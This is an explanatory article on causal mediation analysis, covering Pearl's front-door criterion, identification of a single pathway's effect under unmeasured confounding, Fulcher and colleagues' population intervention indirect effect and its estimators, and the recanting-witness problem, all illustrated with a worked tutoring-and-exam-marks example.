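# Estimating the effect of one causal pathway when the rest of the mechanism is unobserved

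## Causal pathways, confounding and the front-door method

Causal mediation analysis is the statistical study of how a cause produces its effect. A cause often acts through several pathways, or chains of intermediate causes, and mediation analysis tries to estimate how much of the effect runs along one of them. Epidemiologists, sociologists and economists use it to study people and institutions. More recently, researchers have applied it to neural networks to estimate how much of a network's behaviour passes through one of its parts. Investigators can usually measure only one or two pathways. Whether the unmeasured pathways bias the estimate for a measured one depends on assumptions that are easier to state with a causal graph than in ordinary language.

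### Causal graphs

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. No chain of arrows leads back to the variable where it started. Judea Pearl (1995) pointed out in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* that the substantive assumptions lie in the arrows an analyst leaves out, because omitting an arrow means assuming that one variable has no direct influence on another.

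Suppose a researcher wants to know whether private tutoring (A) raises a pupil's exam mark (Y). Tutoring leads pupils to practise more at home (M), which raises their marks, so the graph contains the chain A → M → Y. Practice is a mediator, a variable through which the cause affects the outcome. But wealthy parents are more likely to hire tutors and also to send their children to better schools, which would raise marks with or without a tutor. Parental wealth (U) is a confounder, a common cause of A and Y, so the graph also contains A ← U → Y. Tutored pupils would therefore score higher on average even if tutoring had no effect.

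A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A back-door path from tutoring (A) to marks (Y) begins with an arrow pointing into A, as in A ← U → Y, where U is parental wealth. This path creates an association between tutoring and marks that is not an effect of tutoring. The researcher can block it by comparing only pupils whose parents are about equally wealthy, which statisticians call conditioning on wealth or adjusting for it.

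Conditioning on a variable can also introduce bias. Suppose the school's advanced class admits pupils who either have a tutor or show talent for the subject, and that tutoring and talent are unrelated in the school as a whole. The class is then a collider, a variable that two arrows on a path point into (tutoring → class ← talent). A collider blocks the path it sits on, but conditioning on it, or on something it causes, opens that path. Inside the advanced class, any pupil without a tutor must be talented, so the untutored pupils there will tend to get better marks and tutoring will look harmful.

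Pearl's back-door criterion turns these points into a rule. Adjusting for a set of measured variables is enough if the cause influences none of them and they block every back-door path from cause to outcome. The effect is then identifiable, which means that one can compute it uniquely from the distribution of the observed variables, given the assumptions in the graph. A large enough sample will bring the estimate as close to the truth as one likes (such an estimate is called consistent). Pearl noted that one can show an effect is not identifiable by finding two models that both fit the graph and generate exactly the same observed data but imply different effects. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help, because both models would still fit it equally well.

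### Writing down what would have happened

Graphs show which variables influence which, and the literature uses a second notation to express how large an influence is. Let A be 1 for a pupil with a tutor and 0 for a pupil without one. Y(a) is the mark the pupil would get if someone set her tutoring to a, so Y(1) − Y(0) is the effect of tutoring on her. Researchers can observe only one of the two marks for each pupil, so they estimate the average effect over many pupils instead. Similarly, M(a) is the number of hours a week she would practise if someone set her tutoring to a. If she would practise two hours a week without a tutor and four with one, then M(0) = 2 and M(1) = 4.

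Y(a, m) is the mark the pupil would get if someone set her tutoring to a and her practice to m. Most of the theory of pathways rests on a related expression, Y(a, M(a′)), which is her mark when tutoring is set to a but practice takes the value it would have had under a′. When a and a′ are the same, this is Y(a). When they differ, the expression combines two conditions. For example, Y(0, M(1)) is her mark without a tutor but with the four hours of practice that a tutor would have led her to do. We could make an untutored pupil practise for four hours, but we could not observe that four is the right number for her, because she has never had the tutor.

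A choice can have no effect on average and still make a large difference to one individual. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the field's main frameworks, borrows an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads is worth as much as calling tails, so the effect of the choice is zero. But given how the coin landed, calling tails would have won you $10,000. The review labels the question about the policy interventional and the question about your particular flip counterfactual. The mixed quantity Y(0, M(1)) is closer to the counterfactual kind, because it combines what the same pupil would do under two different treatments.

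### The front-door method

If nobody recorded the parents' wealth, we can't adjust for it, and the back-door path stays open. Pearl showed in 1995 that a well-placed mediator can still let us estimate the effect. He called the method the front-door criterion, and it has two steps.

The first step estimates the effect of the cause on the mediator. In the tutoring graph, wealth influences who has a tutor and what marks pupils get, but we assume it does not directly influence how much they practise. The only back-door path from A to M is then A ← U → Y ← M, which is blocked because Y is a collider. A plain comparison of how much tutored and untutored pupils practise therefore gives the effect of A on M.

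The second step estimates the effect of the mediator on the outcome with the cause held fixed. The back-door path M ← A ← U → Y is open here, since pupils who practise a lot are more often tutored and so more often rich. Because the path passes through A, which is measured, the researcher can block it by comparing pupils who practise a lot with pupils who practise little, separately among the tutored and the untutored. The researcher then combines the results of the two steps, which in a linear model means multiplying them. Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024) explain in *The Paper of How* that, intuitively, the method breaks one relationship that is not identifiable into two that are.

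The second step also requires that some tutored pupils practise little and some untutored pupils practise a lot. Otherwise, the effect of practice cannot be separated from the effect of tutoring. Bellemare and colleagues call this the full-support requirement and show that when only one of these two conditions fails, the method may still recover the effect for one group, such as those who received the treatment.

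Two conditions on the graph make the method valid. The names used here appear in OSE Data Science's *Front-door identification*, a teaching notebook:

- **Exhaustiveness.** The measured mediators intercept every directed path from the cause to the outcome.
- **Isolation.** No unblocked back-door path connects the cause to the mediators, and conditioning on the cause blocks every back-door path from the mediators to the outcome.

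Pearl's theorem lists three conditions because he counts the two halves of isolation separately. In the tutoring example, both interception and isolation are easy to doubt. Tutoring may also raise a pupil's confidence, which would be a pathway that practice does not intercept. If wealthy parents provide a quiet room to study in, wealth influences practice directly and isolation fails.

### Smoking, tar and lung cancer

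In Pearl's standard illustration, smoking is the cause, lung cancer is the outcome and tar deposits in the lungs are the mediator. The unobserved confounder is a hypothetical genotype that causes both cancer and a craving for nicotine. In a lecture, Pearl described two camps, one that thinks smoking causes cancer and one that blames the genotype. A statistician tells them that the data cannot settle the dispute because any data would fit either extreme account perfectly. Then somebody proposes measuring tar. If smoking leads to tar, and tar leads to cancer among both smokers and non-smokers, the effect of smoking can be calculated from these two steps without finding the gene.

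The 1995 paper set the condition that smoking must affect lung cancer only through tar, which critics have not accepted. Bellemare and colleagues relay two objections, citing the economist Guido Imbens among others. Smoking may cause cancer by routes that don't involve tar, and a hazardous workplace may both deposit tar in the lungs and cause cancer.

A route that bypasses tar violates exhaustiveness, so the front-door estimate no longer equals the total effect of smoking. Both of its steps may still be sound, in which case it still gives the effect through tar. The workplace violates isolation because holding smoking fixed does not block the path tar ← workplace → cancer. This biases the second step, so the estimate is wrong even for the effect through tar.

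Convincing applications of the front-door method have been scarce. Bellemare and colleagues found only two earlier published papers in social science that used it, both by Glynn and Kashin, who conceded that the assumptions did not hold in their data. Bellemare and colleagues propose tipping on Uber and Lyft as a better case. Passengers who authorise a shared ride tip less, but they are also people drawn to a lower fare, so the comparison is confounded. Whether a passenger who authorised sharing actually shares depends on who else is travelling the same way at the time. They argue that this is as good as random once the analysis accounts for the full fare, origin, destination and two-hour time slot, so actual sharing can serve as the mediator. They conclude that the type of customer who opts in explains almost all of the gap in tips. They also had to defend exhaustiveness, the assumption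 that authorising affects tips only through actual sharing. Passengers who saved money by agreeing to share might feel more generous, which would be a second pathway, but they argue that their data and their measure of tips as a percentage of the full fare rule this out. The application seems convincing largely because an algorithm, not a person, determined whether each passenger who authorised sharing actually shared.

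Exhaustiveness is necessary for estimating the total effect with Pearl's front-door formula. Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, examined which of Pearl's conditions are strictly necessary, and found that the formula still gives the right answer in some graphs that violate one or both halves of isolation. They showed that exhaustiveness can't be dropped by considering a graph with a pathway that misses the mediator and deleting every arrow that is not on that pathway. The mediator then has no connection to the cause or the outcome, so a formula that works through the mediator returns an effect of zero, even though the cause does influence the outcome.

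### Where the one-pathway question came from

An investigator who wants to know only how much of the effect passes through the mediator is in a different position, as sociologists recognized. They were interested in intermediate variables long before Pearl's graphs. In 1950, according to Shimizu's Japanese summary of Morgan and Winship, *Mechanisms and Causal Explanation* (2015), Patricia Kendall and Paul Lazarsfeld considered what happens when an analyst adds a third "test" variable to the relation between a cause and an outcome. They called the result an interpretation if the test variable comes after the cause and intervenes between it and the outcome, which makes it a mediator in present terms. They called the result an explanation if the test variable comes before the cause and may be a common source of both, which would now be called a confounder. The survey tables can look identical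 in the two cases, and only the order of events distinguishes them. Lazarsfeld's 1955 definition, which *Causal diagrams and causal mechanisms* (2016) quotes by way of the sociologist Peter Hedström, accordingly called a relation causal if it persists when any factor that comes before the cause is held fixed.

Stephen Morgan and Christopher Winship returned to intervening variables in chapter 10 of their textbook *Counterfactuals and Causal Inference*, starting with a criticism of estimates of total effects. Angrist and Krueger had estimated the effect of schooling on earnings by using people's quarter of birth as a nearly random influence on how long they stayed in school. Rosenzweig and Wolpin objected that schooling raises wages directly but also lowers them by leaving less time to gain work experience. The quarter-of-birth estimate combines these two effects, while someone deciding between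 more schooling and more on-the-job training would want to know each effect separately.

Morgan and Winship then asked what remains of the front-door method if its conditions fail. Their basic graph has two mediators, M and N, which together carry the whole effect of the cause. If both are measured, the total effect is identifiable. If N is unmeasured, the total effect cannot be identified, and an analyst who takes M for the whole mechanism will underestimate the total when the effect through N is positive and overestimate it when that effect is negative. But the analyst can still estimate the effect of the cause on M, the effect of M on the outcome, and the part of the total effect that runs through M. By contrast, Shimizu remarks that in the graph where the confounder also influences M, not even a part is recoverable. Estimating the effect of one pathway therefore requires isolation but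 not exhaustiveness. For practical cases, Morgan and Winship refer to a 2013 chapter by Carly Knight and Winship, *The Causal Implications of Mechanistic Thinking*, which also develops an example of the main danger, that the unmeasured pathway influences the measured one. They warn that ruling this out often requires a very detailed theory of the mechanism.

Recovering one pathway's share in this way is sometimes called partial identification, but in most of statistics and economics that term means that the data narrow an effect down to a range, say between two and nine exam marks. Bellemare and colleagues use it in that sense when they credit Glynn and Kashin with "partially identifying" an effect and so establishing reasonable bounds on it. Here, partial identification means identifying a single value for one part of the effect, and a range of values is called bounds.

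"No interaction" is just as ambiguous, and confusing its two meanings does more harm because they are different assumptions about the world. It can mean that nothing on an unmeasured pathway affects the measured one, which would be false if the confidence a pupil gained from tutoring led her to practise more. It can also mean that the pathways' effects on the outcome add together, which would be false if an hour of practice helped a confident pupil more than a timid one.

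## Estimating one pathway while the others stay unmeasured

Suppose tutoring raises marks in two ways, by getting pupils to practise more and by making them more confident. A researcher has recorded how much each pupil practises but has no data on confidence or parental wealth. Morgan and Winship's graph with an unmeasured second mediator fits this case. In the notation of Shimizu's summary, the cause D is tutoring, the measured mediator M is practice, the unmeasured mediator N is confidence, the hidden confounder U is parental wealth, and the outcome Y is the exam mark. The arrows are D → M → Y, D → N → Y and D ← U → Y.

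### Following the paths

The difference in practice between pupils with more and less tutoring is the effect of tutoring on practice, because the exam mark, Y, blocks the other two paths between tutoring and practice. Y is a collider on the path through wealth, D ← U → Y ← M, as in the front-door graph, and on the one path that confidence adds, D → N → Y ← M. If the researcher looked only at pupils who passed the exam, the difference would no longer equal the effect, because passing depends on the mark and selecting on passing would open both paths.

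To estimate the effect of practice on marks, we compare pupils who have equal amounts of tutoring, as in the front-door method. This blocks the path through wealth, M ← D ← U → Y, and the new one through confidence, M ← D → N → Y. There are no other back-door paths, because only D influences M. The comparison also opens no new paths, because D has only one arrow pointing into it, so it can't be a collider.

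The researcher doesn't have to measure wealth (U) or confidence (N), as long as each influences practice (M) only through tutoring (D). An arrow from N to M would create a back-door path that doesn't go through D.

A similar argument doesn't work for the rest of the effect. The researcher can't estimate how tutoring changes confidence without data on confidence. The association between tutoring and marks at a fixed level of practice doesn't isolate the confidence pathway either, because D ← U → Y is still open.

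### A numerical example

Four equations turn the graph into something we can calculate with:

- D = 0.5 + U + noise
- M = 0.5D + noise
- N = 0.4D + noise
- Y = 2M + 3N + U + noise

U and the four noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. D is the amount of tutoring, measured relative to a reference level. One more unit of tutoring raises practice by 0.5, and each unit of practice raises the mark by 2, so the effect through practice is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. The effect through confidence is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and the total effect is 2.2.

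A researcher who sees only D, M and Y can use the method Bellemare and colleagues give for linear models, which takes two ordinary regressions. With enough data, regressing M on D gives a coefficient of 0.5, and regressing Y on both M and D gives a coefficient of 2 on M. The product of the two coefficients is 1.0, which is correct.

The regression of Y on M and D also returns a coefficient of 1.7 for D, which overstates the effect of tutoring through routes other than M. That effect is 1.2, and the other 0.5 comes from wealth. D has a variance of 2, half of it due to U, so a pupil with one more unit of tutoring has on average half a unit more of U, and U adds directly to the mark. Regressing Y on D alone includes the same 0.5 and returns 2.7 instead of the total effect of 2.2.

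More data would not separate the two parts of the 1.7, because two other sets of equations generate exactly the same distribution of D, M and Y as the original. In the first, wealth has no influence on marks, and a unit of tutoring raises confidence by about 0.57 instead of 0.4. In the second, confidence has no influence on marks, and wealth counts 3.4 times as much as in the original. Both also require adjusting the average mark and the amount of noise in it.

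| Version | Effect through M | Effect through N | Part of the 1.7 due to U | Total effect of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original equations | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Wealth does not influence marks | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Confidence does not influence marks | 1.0 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The data are consistent with a total effect of 1.0, 2.2 or 2.7, but the effect through practice is 1.0 in all three cases.

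### The population intervention indirect effect

Multiplying two coefficients works because the equations are linear. In *Robust inference on population indirect causal effects*, Fulcher, Shpitser and colleagues (2017) proved a result that does not depend on the form of the equations, but they had to choose carefully which indirect effect to estimate.

The usual choice is the natural indirect effect, the average of Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)). This is how much the average score would fall if every pupil had a tutor but practised as much as they would have without one. Estimating it requires knowing how untutored pupils would have scored with a tutor, which the tutored pupils' scores don't reliably show because of hidden differences in wealth. In a separate manuscript, Fulcher and two co-authors showed that the natural indirect effect is still identifiable if the mediator and the hidden confounder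 have additive effects on the outcome. This holds in the numerical example, but in real data it is a further assumption that needs to be justified.

Fulcher and colleagues started instead from the population intervention effect, which Hubbard and van der Laan had defined in 2008 as the average of Y − Y(0). It compares the population as it is with the same population had nobody been exposed. This suits harmful exposures, since the investigator doesn't have to imagine forcing everyone to be exposed. (The literature abbreviates this effect to PIE, which is also an abbreviation for the pure indirect effect, a different quantity.) Fulcher and colleagues split it into two parts:

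- the population intervention indirect effect, the average of Y(D, M(D)) − Y(D, M(0));
- the population intervention direct effect, the average of Y(D, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)).

The indirect part holds each pupil's actual tutoring fixed and changes only their practice. A tutored pupil who practises four hours a week, but would have practised two without the tutor, contributes her actual mark minus the mark she would get with the same tutor and two hours of practice. An untutored pupil contributes zero because her practice is already at its untutored level. For a yes-or-no exposure, the population intervention indirect effect is therefore the average effect through the mediator among exposed people, multiplied by the share of people who are exposed.

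In the numerical example, average tutoring is 0.5. Setting everyone's practice to what it would be at D = 0 would lower the average mark by 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the population intervention indirect effect is 0.5. The overall population intervention effect is 2.2 × 0.5 = 1.1.

### The assumptions and the formula

Fulcher and colleagues label their three assumptions M1, M2 and M3. Bai, Cui and Sun (2025), in *Proximal Inference for Indirect and Intervening Effects in Population Interventions*, write them out formally. With C for the measured background variables, they are:

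- M1: a person with D = d and M = m has the outcome Y(d, m), and likewise a person with D = d has the mediator value M(d).
- M2: M(d) is independent of D among people with the same C.
- M3: Y(d, m) is independent of M(d\*) among people with D = d and the same C, for all values d, d\* and m.

M1 links the hypothetical quantities to the recorded ones. Under M2, no unmeasured variable confounds tutoring and practice. When d and d\* are equal, M3 similarly rules out confounding between practice and marks, so that among equally tutored pupils, those who practise more would not have scored better anyway. When d and d\* differ, M3 also relates a pupil's mark with a tutor to the amount she would have practised without one. No experiment can observe both for the same pupil, and Bai and colleagues call the assumption untestable even in principle. Researchers call it a cross-world assumption.

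The numerical example satisfies M2 and M3. M(d\*) is 0.5d\* plus the noise in practice, which is independent of how much tutoring a pupil gets. Y(d, m) is 2m + 1.2d plus wealth, the noise in the mark, and three times the noise in confidence. M(d\*) and Y(d, m) share no random term, so they are independent. If confidence influenced practice, the noise in confidence would appear in both.

The natural indirect effect needs a fourth assumption, M4, that no unmeasured variable confounds the exposure and the outcome. Fulcher and colleagues could drop it. Besides M1 to M3, they require only that every exposure level, and every mediator value at each exposure level, has some chance of occurring whatever a person's background. The data give the average of Y directly. What remains is the average of Y(D, M(0)), which they call Ψ:

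Ψ = Σ E(Y | D = d, M = m, C = c) × Pr(M = m | D = 0, C = c) × Pr(D = d | C = c) × Pr(C = c)

The sum runs over all values of d, m and c, and the terms are:

- E(Y | D = d, M = m, C = c), the average mark of pupils with a given amount of tutoring, practice and background;
- Pr(M = m | D = 0, C = c), how common that amount of practice is among untutored pupils with the same background;
- Pr(D = d | C = c), how common that amount of tutoring is among pupils with that background;
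- Pr(C = c), how common the background is.

The formula keeps the actual distribution of tutoring and background, assigns everyone the practice habits of untutored pupils, and uses the marks that pupils with each combination actually get. The population intervention indirect effect is the average of Y minus Ψ.

The proof goes the same way. We need the distribution of how much pupils with tutoring d would have practised without it. By M2, this is the same as the distribution of practice among pupils who had no tutor, which we have recorded, by M1. We also need the average of Y(d, m) among pupils with tutoring d who would have practised m hours without it. By M3, we can use the pupils with tutoring d who do practise m hours, and by M1, their recorded marks equal Y(d, m). The proof never uses the marks of one tutoring group to predict those of another, a step that hidden wealth would invalidate.

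The numerical example has no C. Its regression equation is E(Y | D, M) = 2M + 1.7D − 0.25. Practice averages 0 among pupils with D = 0, and tutoring averages 0.5 overall, so Ψ = 2(0) + 1.7(0.5) − 0.25 = 0.6. The average mark is 1.1, and subtracting Ψ gives 0.5, the correct value. The coefficient of 1.7 mixes confidence and wealth, but it adds 0.85 to both the average mark and Ψ, so it cancels out of the difference.

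### Why this is Pearl's formula

Pearl's front-door method also computes Ψ. If the measured mediators intercept every pathway (exhaustiveness), tutoring makes no difference to the mark once practice is fixed. Y(D, M(0)) then equals Y(0), and Ψ is the average mark pupils would get if nobody had a tutor. Without exhaustiveness, the formula gives the same number from the same data, but that number is the average mark pupils would get if only their practice changed to what it would be without a tutor.

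In the example, the number is 0.6, which is the correct average mark with practice set to its untutored level. The average mark with no tutoring would be 0, so someone who wrongly assumed exhaustiveness would report a population intervention effect of 0.5 instead of the true 1.1. Fulcher and colleagues describe their effect as a way to "partially identify" a total effect because it captures the part that escapes the hidden confounding.

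Fulcher and colleagues call their conditions the generalized front-door criterion. Wen, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Causal effects of intervening variables in settings with unmeasured confounding*, object that this criterion drops one assumption but adds a cross-world assumption, which Pearl's result never needed. Fulcher and colleagues note in their appendix that M3 is no longer a cross-world assumption under exhaustiveness, when the mark depends on practice alone. Wen and colleagues also doubt that a quantity nobody could observe can justify real decisions.

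Wen and colleagues keep the formula but interpret it differently. In their main example, chronic pain can lead doctors to prescribe opioids and can also raise mortality in other ways, such as through long-term stress. It is hard to say what intervening on chronic pain would mean, but we could tell doctors to disregard it when they prescribe. This would change the doctor's perception of the pain, which they call an intervening variable. They assume that this perception always matches the patient's pain in the recorded data, so the analyst doesn't need to measure it separately. Ψ is then the average outcome under the new prescribing policy, even though pain still affects mortality by other routes.

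For this to work, the doctor's perception must affect mortality only through the prescription, and pain must affect the prescription only through the doctor's perception. The analyst must also measure the common causes of pain and prescription, and of prescription and mortality. Unlike M3, these conditions are testable in principle, because a trial could randomize what doctors take into account. For tutoring, the intervening variable might be the homework that tutors set, which a school could hand out without hiring tutors. This reading of the formula seems easier to defend than the cross-world one when such a variable exists, but the analysis still needs M3 if nobody can say which part of the exposure acts on the mediator.

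### Plug-in, weighting and doubly robust estimators

An analyst with a large sample and a few yes-or-no variables could estimate Ψ by counting. When there are several continuous background variables, hardly any two people have the same values, so the analyst has to model some of the terms in Ψ. Fulcher and colleagues propose estimators that require models for different terms.

The plug-in estimator uses one model for the mediator given exposure and background, and another for the outcome given exposure, mediator and background, and substitutes the fitted models into the formula. In a linear model without product terms, the estimate is the product of the two regression coefficients and the average exposure, which in the example is 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The estimate is consistent only if both models are correct.

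The weighting estimator needs only the mediator model. It averages the recorded outcomes, weighting each person by the probability of their mediator value without the exposure, divided by the probability of that value at their actual exposure. If two hours of practice is three times as common among untutored pupils as among tutored ones, a tutored pupil who practises two hours counts three times. Untutored pupils have a weight of one. In the weighted sample, the share of pupils who are tutored is the same as in the original sample, but practice hours are distributed as they are among untutored pupils.

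Another estimator uses models of the outcome and the exposure instead of a mediator model. It takes the observed mediator values of the unexposed people, predicts the outcome for each value at every exposure level, and averages these predictions, weighting each exposure level by how common it is. Both models have to be correct.

The doubly robust estimator combines all three models. It adds two corrections to the plug-in prediction: a weighted average of the outcome model's errors, and a comparison of unexposed people's mediator values with the mediator model's predictions for them. The estimate is consistent if either the mediator model is correct or the outcome and exposure models both are, and the analyst doesn't need to know which. Fulcher and colleagues believed it to be the first doubly robust estimator of Pearl's front-door formula. Double robustness protects only against errors in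 the statistical models. If an unmeasured variable confounds the mediator and the outcome, all four estimators converge on a wrong answer, so Fulcher and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis when such confounding is a concern.

They tested the estimators on 10,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 people each, with a true effect of about −4.6. Three background variables influenced both exposure and outcome, but only two also influenced the mediator, so leaving out the third simulates a hidden confounder like U. Each cell below gives the average error as a share of the true effect, then how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect.

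| What is wrong with the models | Plug-in | Weighting | Outcome and exposure | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | under 1%; 95% | under 1%; 95% | under 1%; 95% | under 1%; 95% |
| Exposure–outcome confounder left out | under 1%; 95% | under 1%; 95% | under 1%; 94% | under 1%; 94% |
| Outcome and exposure models | 31% too small; 23% | under 1%; 95% | 33% too large; 70% | under 1%; 94% |
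| Mediator model | 88% too large; 12% | 118% too large; 10% | under 1%; 95% | under 1%; 95% |

Leaving out the confounder of exposure and outcome did not worsen any of the estimates, as the theory predicts. Using a wrong model made them much worse, except those from the doubly robust estimator. When every model was correct, that estimator's variance was only slightly higher than the plug-in estimator's, at 0.56 compared with 0.50.

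### Savings for childbirth in Zanzibar

Fulcher and colleagues applied the method to Safer Deliveries, a programme in Zanzibar, Tanzania, that encouraged women to give birth in health facilities. Community health workers visited pregnant women at home with a mobile app, which classed each woman as low, medium or high risk. High-risk women were told to deliver at one of four referral hospitals. The app then calculated how much each woman should save for the delivery, and on average it recommended more for high-risk women.

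The exposure was being classed as high risk, the mediator was the recommended amount, and the outcome was how much the woman and her family had saved by the birth. The programme had not recorded most of the social and economic factors that might be related to both a woman's risk category and her ability to save, so exposure and outcome were probably confounded. The method also allows for the possibility that the classification could affect savings directly, for instance by worrying a family into saving more regardless of what the app recommended.

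The assumptions about the mediator were easier to defend because an algorithm set it, as in the study of tipping, where an algorithm decided who shared a ride. The app based its recommendation on the delivery location, which depended on the risk category and the distance to a suitable facility. Fulcher and colleagues adjusted for the woman's district, but women in the same district can live at different distances from a hospital. If distance also affects how much families save, some confounding would remain.

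The analysis covered 4,102 women, of whom 738 (18%) were high risk. They had saved $14.09 on average. The question was how much this average would have changed if every woman had received the recommendation for women at low or medium risk.

| Estimator | Effect on average savings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | $0.22 | $0.15 to $0.30 |
| Weighting | $0.02 | −$0.20 to $0.23 |
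| Outcome and exposure | $0.22 | $0.13 to $0.31 |
| Doubly robust | $0.14 | −$0.03 to $0.32 |

These amounts are small partly because they are averages over all women, but the recommendation would change only for the 18% at high risk. Dividing by that share gives about $1.22 per high-risk woman for the plug-in estimate and $0.78 for the doubly robust estimate.

Fulcher and colleagues concluded that the recommendations affected savings. They had tested each of the other estimators against the doubly robust one and found no evidence of a difference (p = 0.35, 0.14 and 0.36). But the doubly robust interval includes zero, and the weighting estimate is close to zero. The two intervals that exclude zero both come from estimators that rely on a linear model of savings. Finding no difference between imprecise estimates does little to show that this model is right. The data seem compatible with either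 a small effect through the recommendation or none.

### Newer estimators of the same formula

The doubly robust estimator of Fulcher and colleagues can return impossible values. Wen and colleagues simulated a rare outcome, where the true value of Ψ was a probability of 0.0144, and drew 1,000 samples of 100 people in each of four scenarios. In three of the scenarios, the estimator gave a negative probability in 90, 59 and 88 of the 1,000 samples. Wen and colleagues rewrote the formula so that people who already have the target exposure contribute their recorded outcomes and only the others need predictions. This keeps the estimate within the possible range, provided the fitted regressions can't produce values outside it.

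Their version also avoids modelling the mediator directly, which is difficult when it is continuous or when there are several mediators. It can instead use a model that predicts the exposure from the mediator and the background variables, which provides the same information about the weights. This requires specifying four models instead of three, but the estimator is consistent if any one of three combinations of models is correct, rather than one of two.

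*Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model* (Guo, Benkeser and Nabi, 2023) develops estimators that handle several mediators of different types and allow the component models to be fitted with machine learning. Fulcher and colleagues had already mentioned using machine learning, provided the errors of the fitted models shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size. At exactly that rate, halving the error takes sixteen times as much data. Guo and colleagues worked out in more detail when the resulting confidence intervals are valid. They present their estimators mainly for Pearl's total effect, but point out that the same numbers estimate the population intervention indirect effect when exhaustiveness fails and the cross-world assumption holds. *Debiased Front-Door Learners for Heterogeneous Effects* (2025) extends this work to effects that differ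 from person to person.

All of these estimators require that the hidden confounder not affect the mediator. Bai and colleagues relax this requirement with proxies, measured variables that carry information about the confounder. If wealth also influenced practice, the researcher would need one proxy for wealth that has no direct link to practice or marks, and another that has no direct link to tutoring or practice. Both would have to track wealth closely enough to stand in for it. Bai and colleagues applied the method to hazardous drinking and found that it raises the risk of depression through depersonalization, a feeling of detachment from oneself. In their graph, the confounder causes the exposure, as wealth causes tutoring. If tutoring also made pupils more confident, and that confidence led them to practise more, proxies for wealth would not remove the resulting bias.

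## When an unmeasured pathway influences the measured one

Tutoring may make pupils more confident, and confident pupils may then practise more. The numerical example has so far assumed that confidence (N) and practice (M) both respond to tutoring (D) but don't influence each other. This is the first of the two assumptions called "no interaction", and without it the method gives the wrong answer even for one pathway.

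### The path that stays open

The first step of the method still works if we add an arrow from N to M. Every path that could confound tutoring and practice is blocked at the exam mark (Y), which is a collider. An unadjusted comparison therefore still gives the effect of tutoring on practice, including any extra practice that comes from greater confidence.

The second step fails. Shimizu lists four back-door paths between practice and marks in the new graph, where U is parental wealth:

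- M ← D ← U → Y
- M ← D → N → Y
- M ← N ← D ← U → Y
- M ← N → Y

Comparing equally tutored pupils blocks the first three paths, because D is a non-collider on each. The fourth path doesn't contain D, so it stays open. Among equally tutored pupils, those who practise more tend to be more confident, and their confidence would have raised their marks even without the extra practice.

An arrow in the opposite direction would not cause a problem. If practice built confidence, then M → N → Y would be part of the effect of practice on marks, and the method would correctly include it. Over a school year, practice and confidence probably affect each other, so an analyst has to know which changes came first.

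### The example with one more arrow

We change one equation, so that M = 0.5D + 0.6N + noise. As before, N = 0.4D + noise and Y = 2M + 3N + U + noise, and each noise term has a variance of 1. One more unit of tutoring now raises the mark by three routes:

- D → M → Y adds 0.5 × 2 = 1.0.
- D → N → M → Y adds 0.4 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.48.
- D → N → Y adds 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

The effect of everything that passes through practice is 1.48, and the total effect is 2.68.

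Regressing M on D gives 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.74, which is the correct effect of tutoring on practice. But regressing Y on M and D overstates the effect of practice on marks. Among equally tutored pupils, confidence varies only because of its noise term, and practice varies because of 0.6 times that noise plus noise of its own. The variance of practice is therefore 0.36 + 1 = 1.36, and its covariance with confidence is 0.6. A pupil with one more unit of practice has on average 0.6 / 1.36 ≈ 0.44 more units of confidence, which are worth 3 × 0.44 ≈ 1.32 marks. The coefficient on M includes these marks, so it is 2 + 1.32 = 3.32 instead of 2.

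The product of the two coefficients is 0.74 × 3.32 ≈ 2.46, well above both the 1.0 for D → M → Y alone and the 1.48 for everything through practice. The estimate can also be too low. If confidence made pupils complacent and the 0.6 were −0.6, the estimate would be about 0.18, while the true effect through practice would be 0.52.

No test on D, M and Y could detect the extra arrow from confidence to practice, because a model without it can generate exactly the same distribution of these three variables. In that model, a unit of tutoring raises practice by 0.74, a unit of practice raises marks by 3.32, and confidence has a smaller effect on marks (about 0.55), with suitable amounts of noise. The effect of tutoring through practice would then be 0.74 × 3.32, or about 2.46 marks, so the estimate of 2.46 would be correct.

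### The recanting witness

The obvious remedy is to measure confidence. Regressing Y on M, D and N blocks the open path and gives the correct coefficient of 2 on practice. Multiplying this by 0.74 gives 1.48, the effect through all paths that include practice. The researcher can also regress M on D and N, which gives 0.5 for the direct effect of D on M and therefore 1.0 for the effect along D → M → Y alone.

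This works for every route because the equations are linear. Without that assumption, some of the effects can't be estimated even when N is measured. One example is the combined effect of all routes through practice for a pupil who has no tutor. To estimate it, we need the mark she would get if she practised as much as she would with a tutor, but the confidence that directly affects her exam stayed at its untutored level. How much she would practise with a tutor depends on how confident the tutor would make her. We therefore need N(1) to determine her practice and N(0) to determine her mark, and nobody observes both for the same pupil.

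Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) called a variable in this position a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who changes their story. A variable is a recanting witness when a route we want to count and a route we want to exclude both run from the cause through that variable and then separate. Here N is the recanting witness, because we count D → N → M → Y but exclude D → N → Y.

More data would not help, because two models can generate the same data but imply different effects through practice. Suppose the mark also contained the product M × N. The quantity we want would then include 0.6 times the average of N(1) × N(0). In the running example, the noise in a pupil's confidence is the same with or without a tutor, so this average is 1. If the noise were drawn independently under each treatment, the average would be 0. We observe only one of the two values for each pupil, so the data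 would look the same in both cases.

The table lists which effects are identifiable once the researcher has measured confidence. Wealth is still unmeasured, so the last column refers to the population intervention version of each effect, in which tutoring keeps its actual value except along the routes being studied.

| Routes counted | Effect of one unit of tutoring | Identifiable without linear equations? |
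|---|---|---|
| D → M → Y only | 1.0 | Yes |
| D → N → M → Y only | 0.48 | No |
| D → N → Y only | 1.2 | No |
| Everything through M | 1.48 | No |
| Everything through N | 1.68 | Yes |

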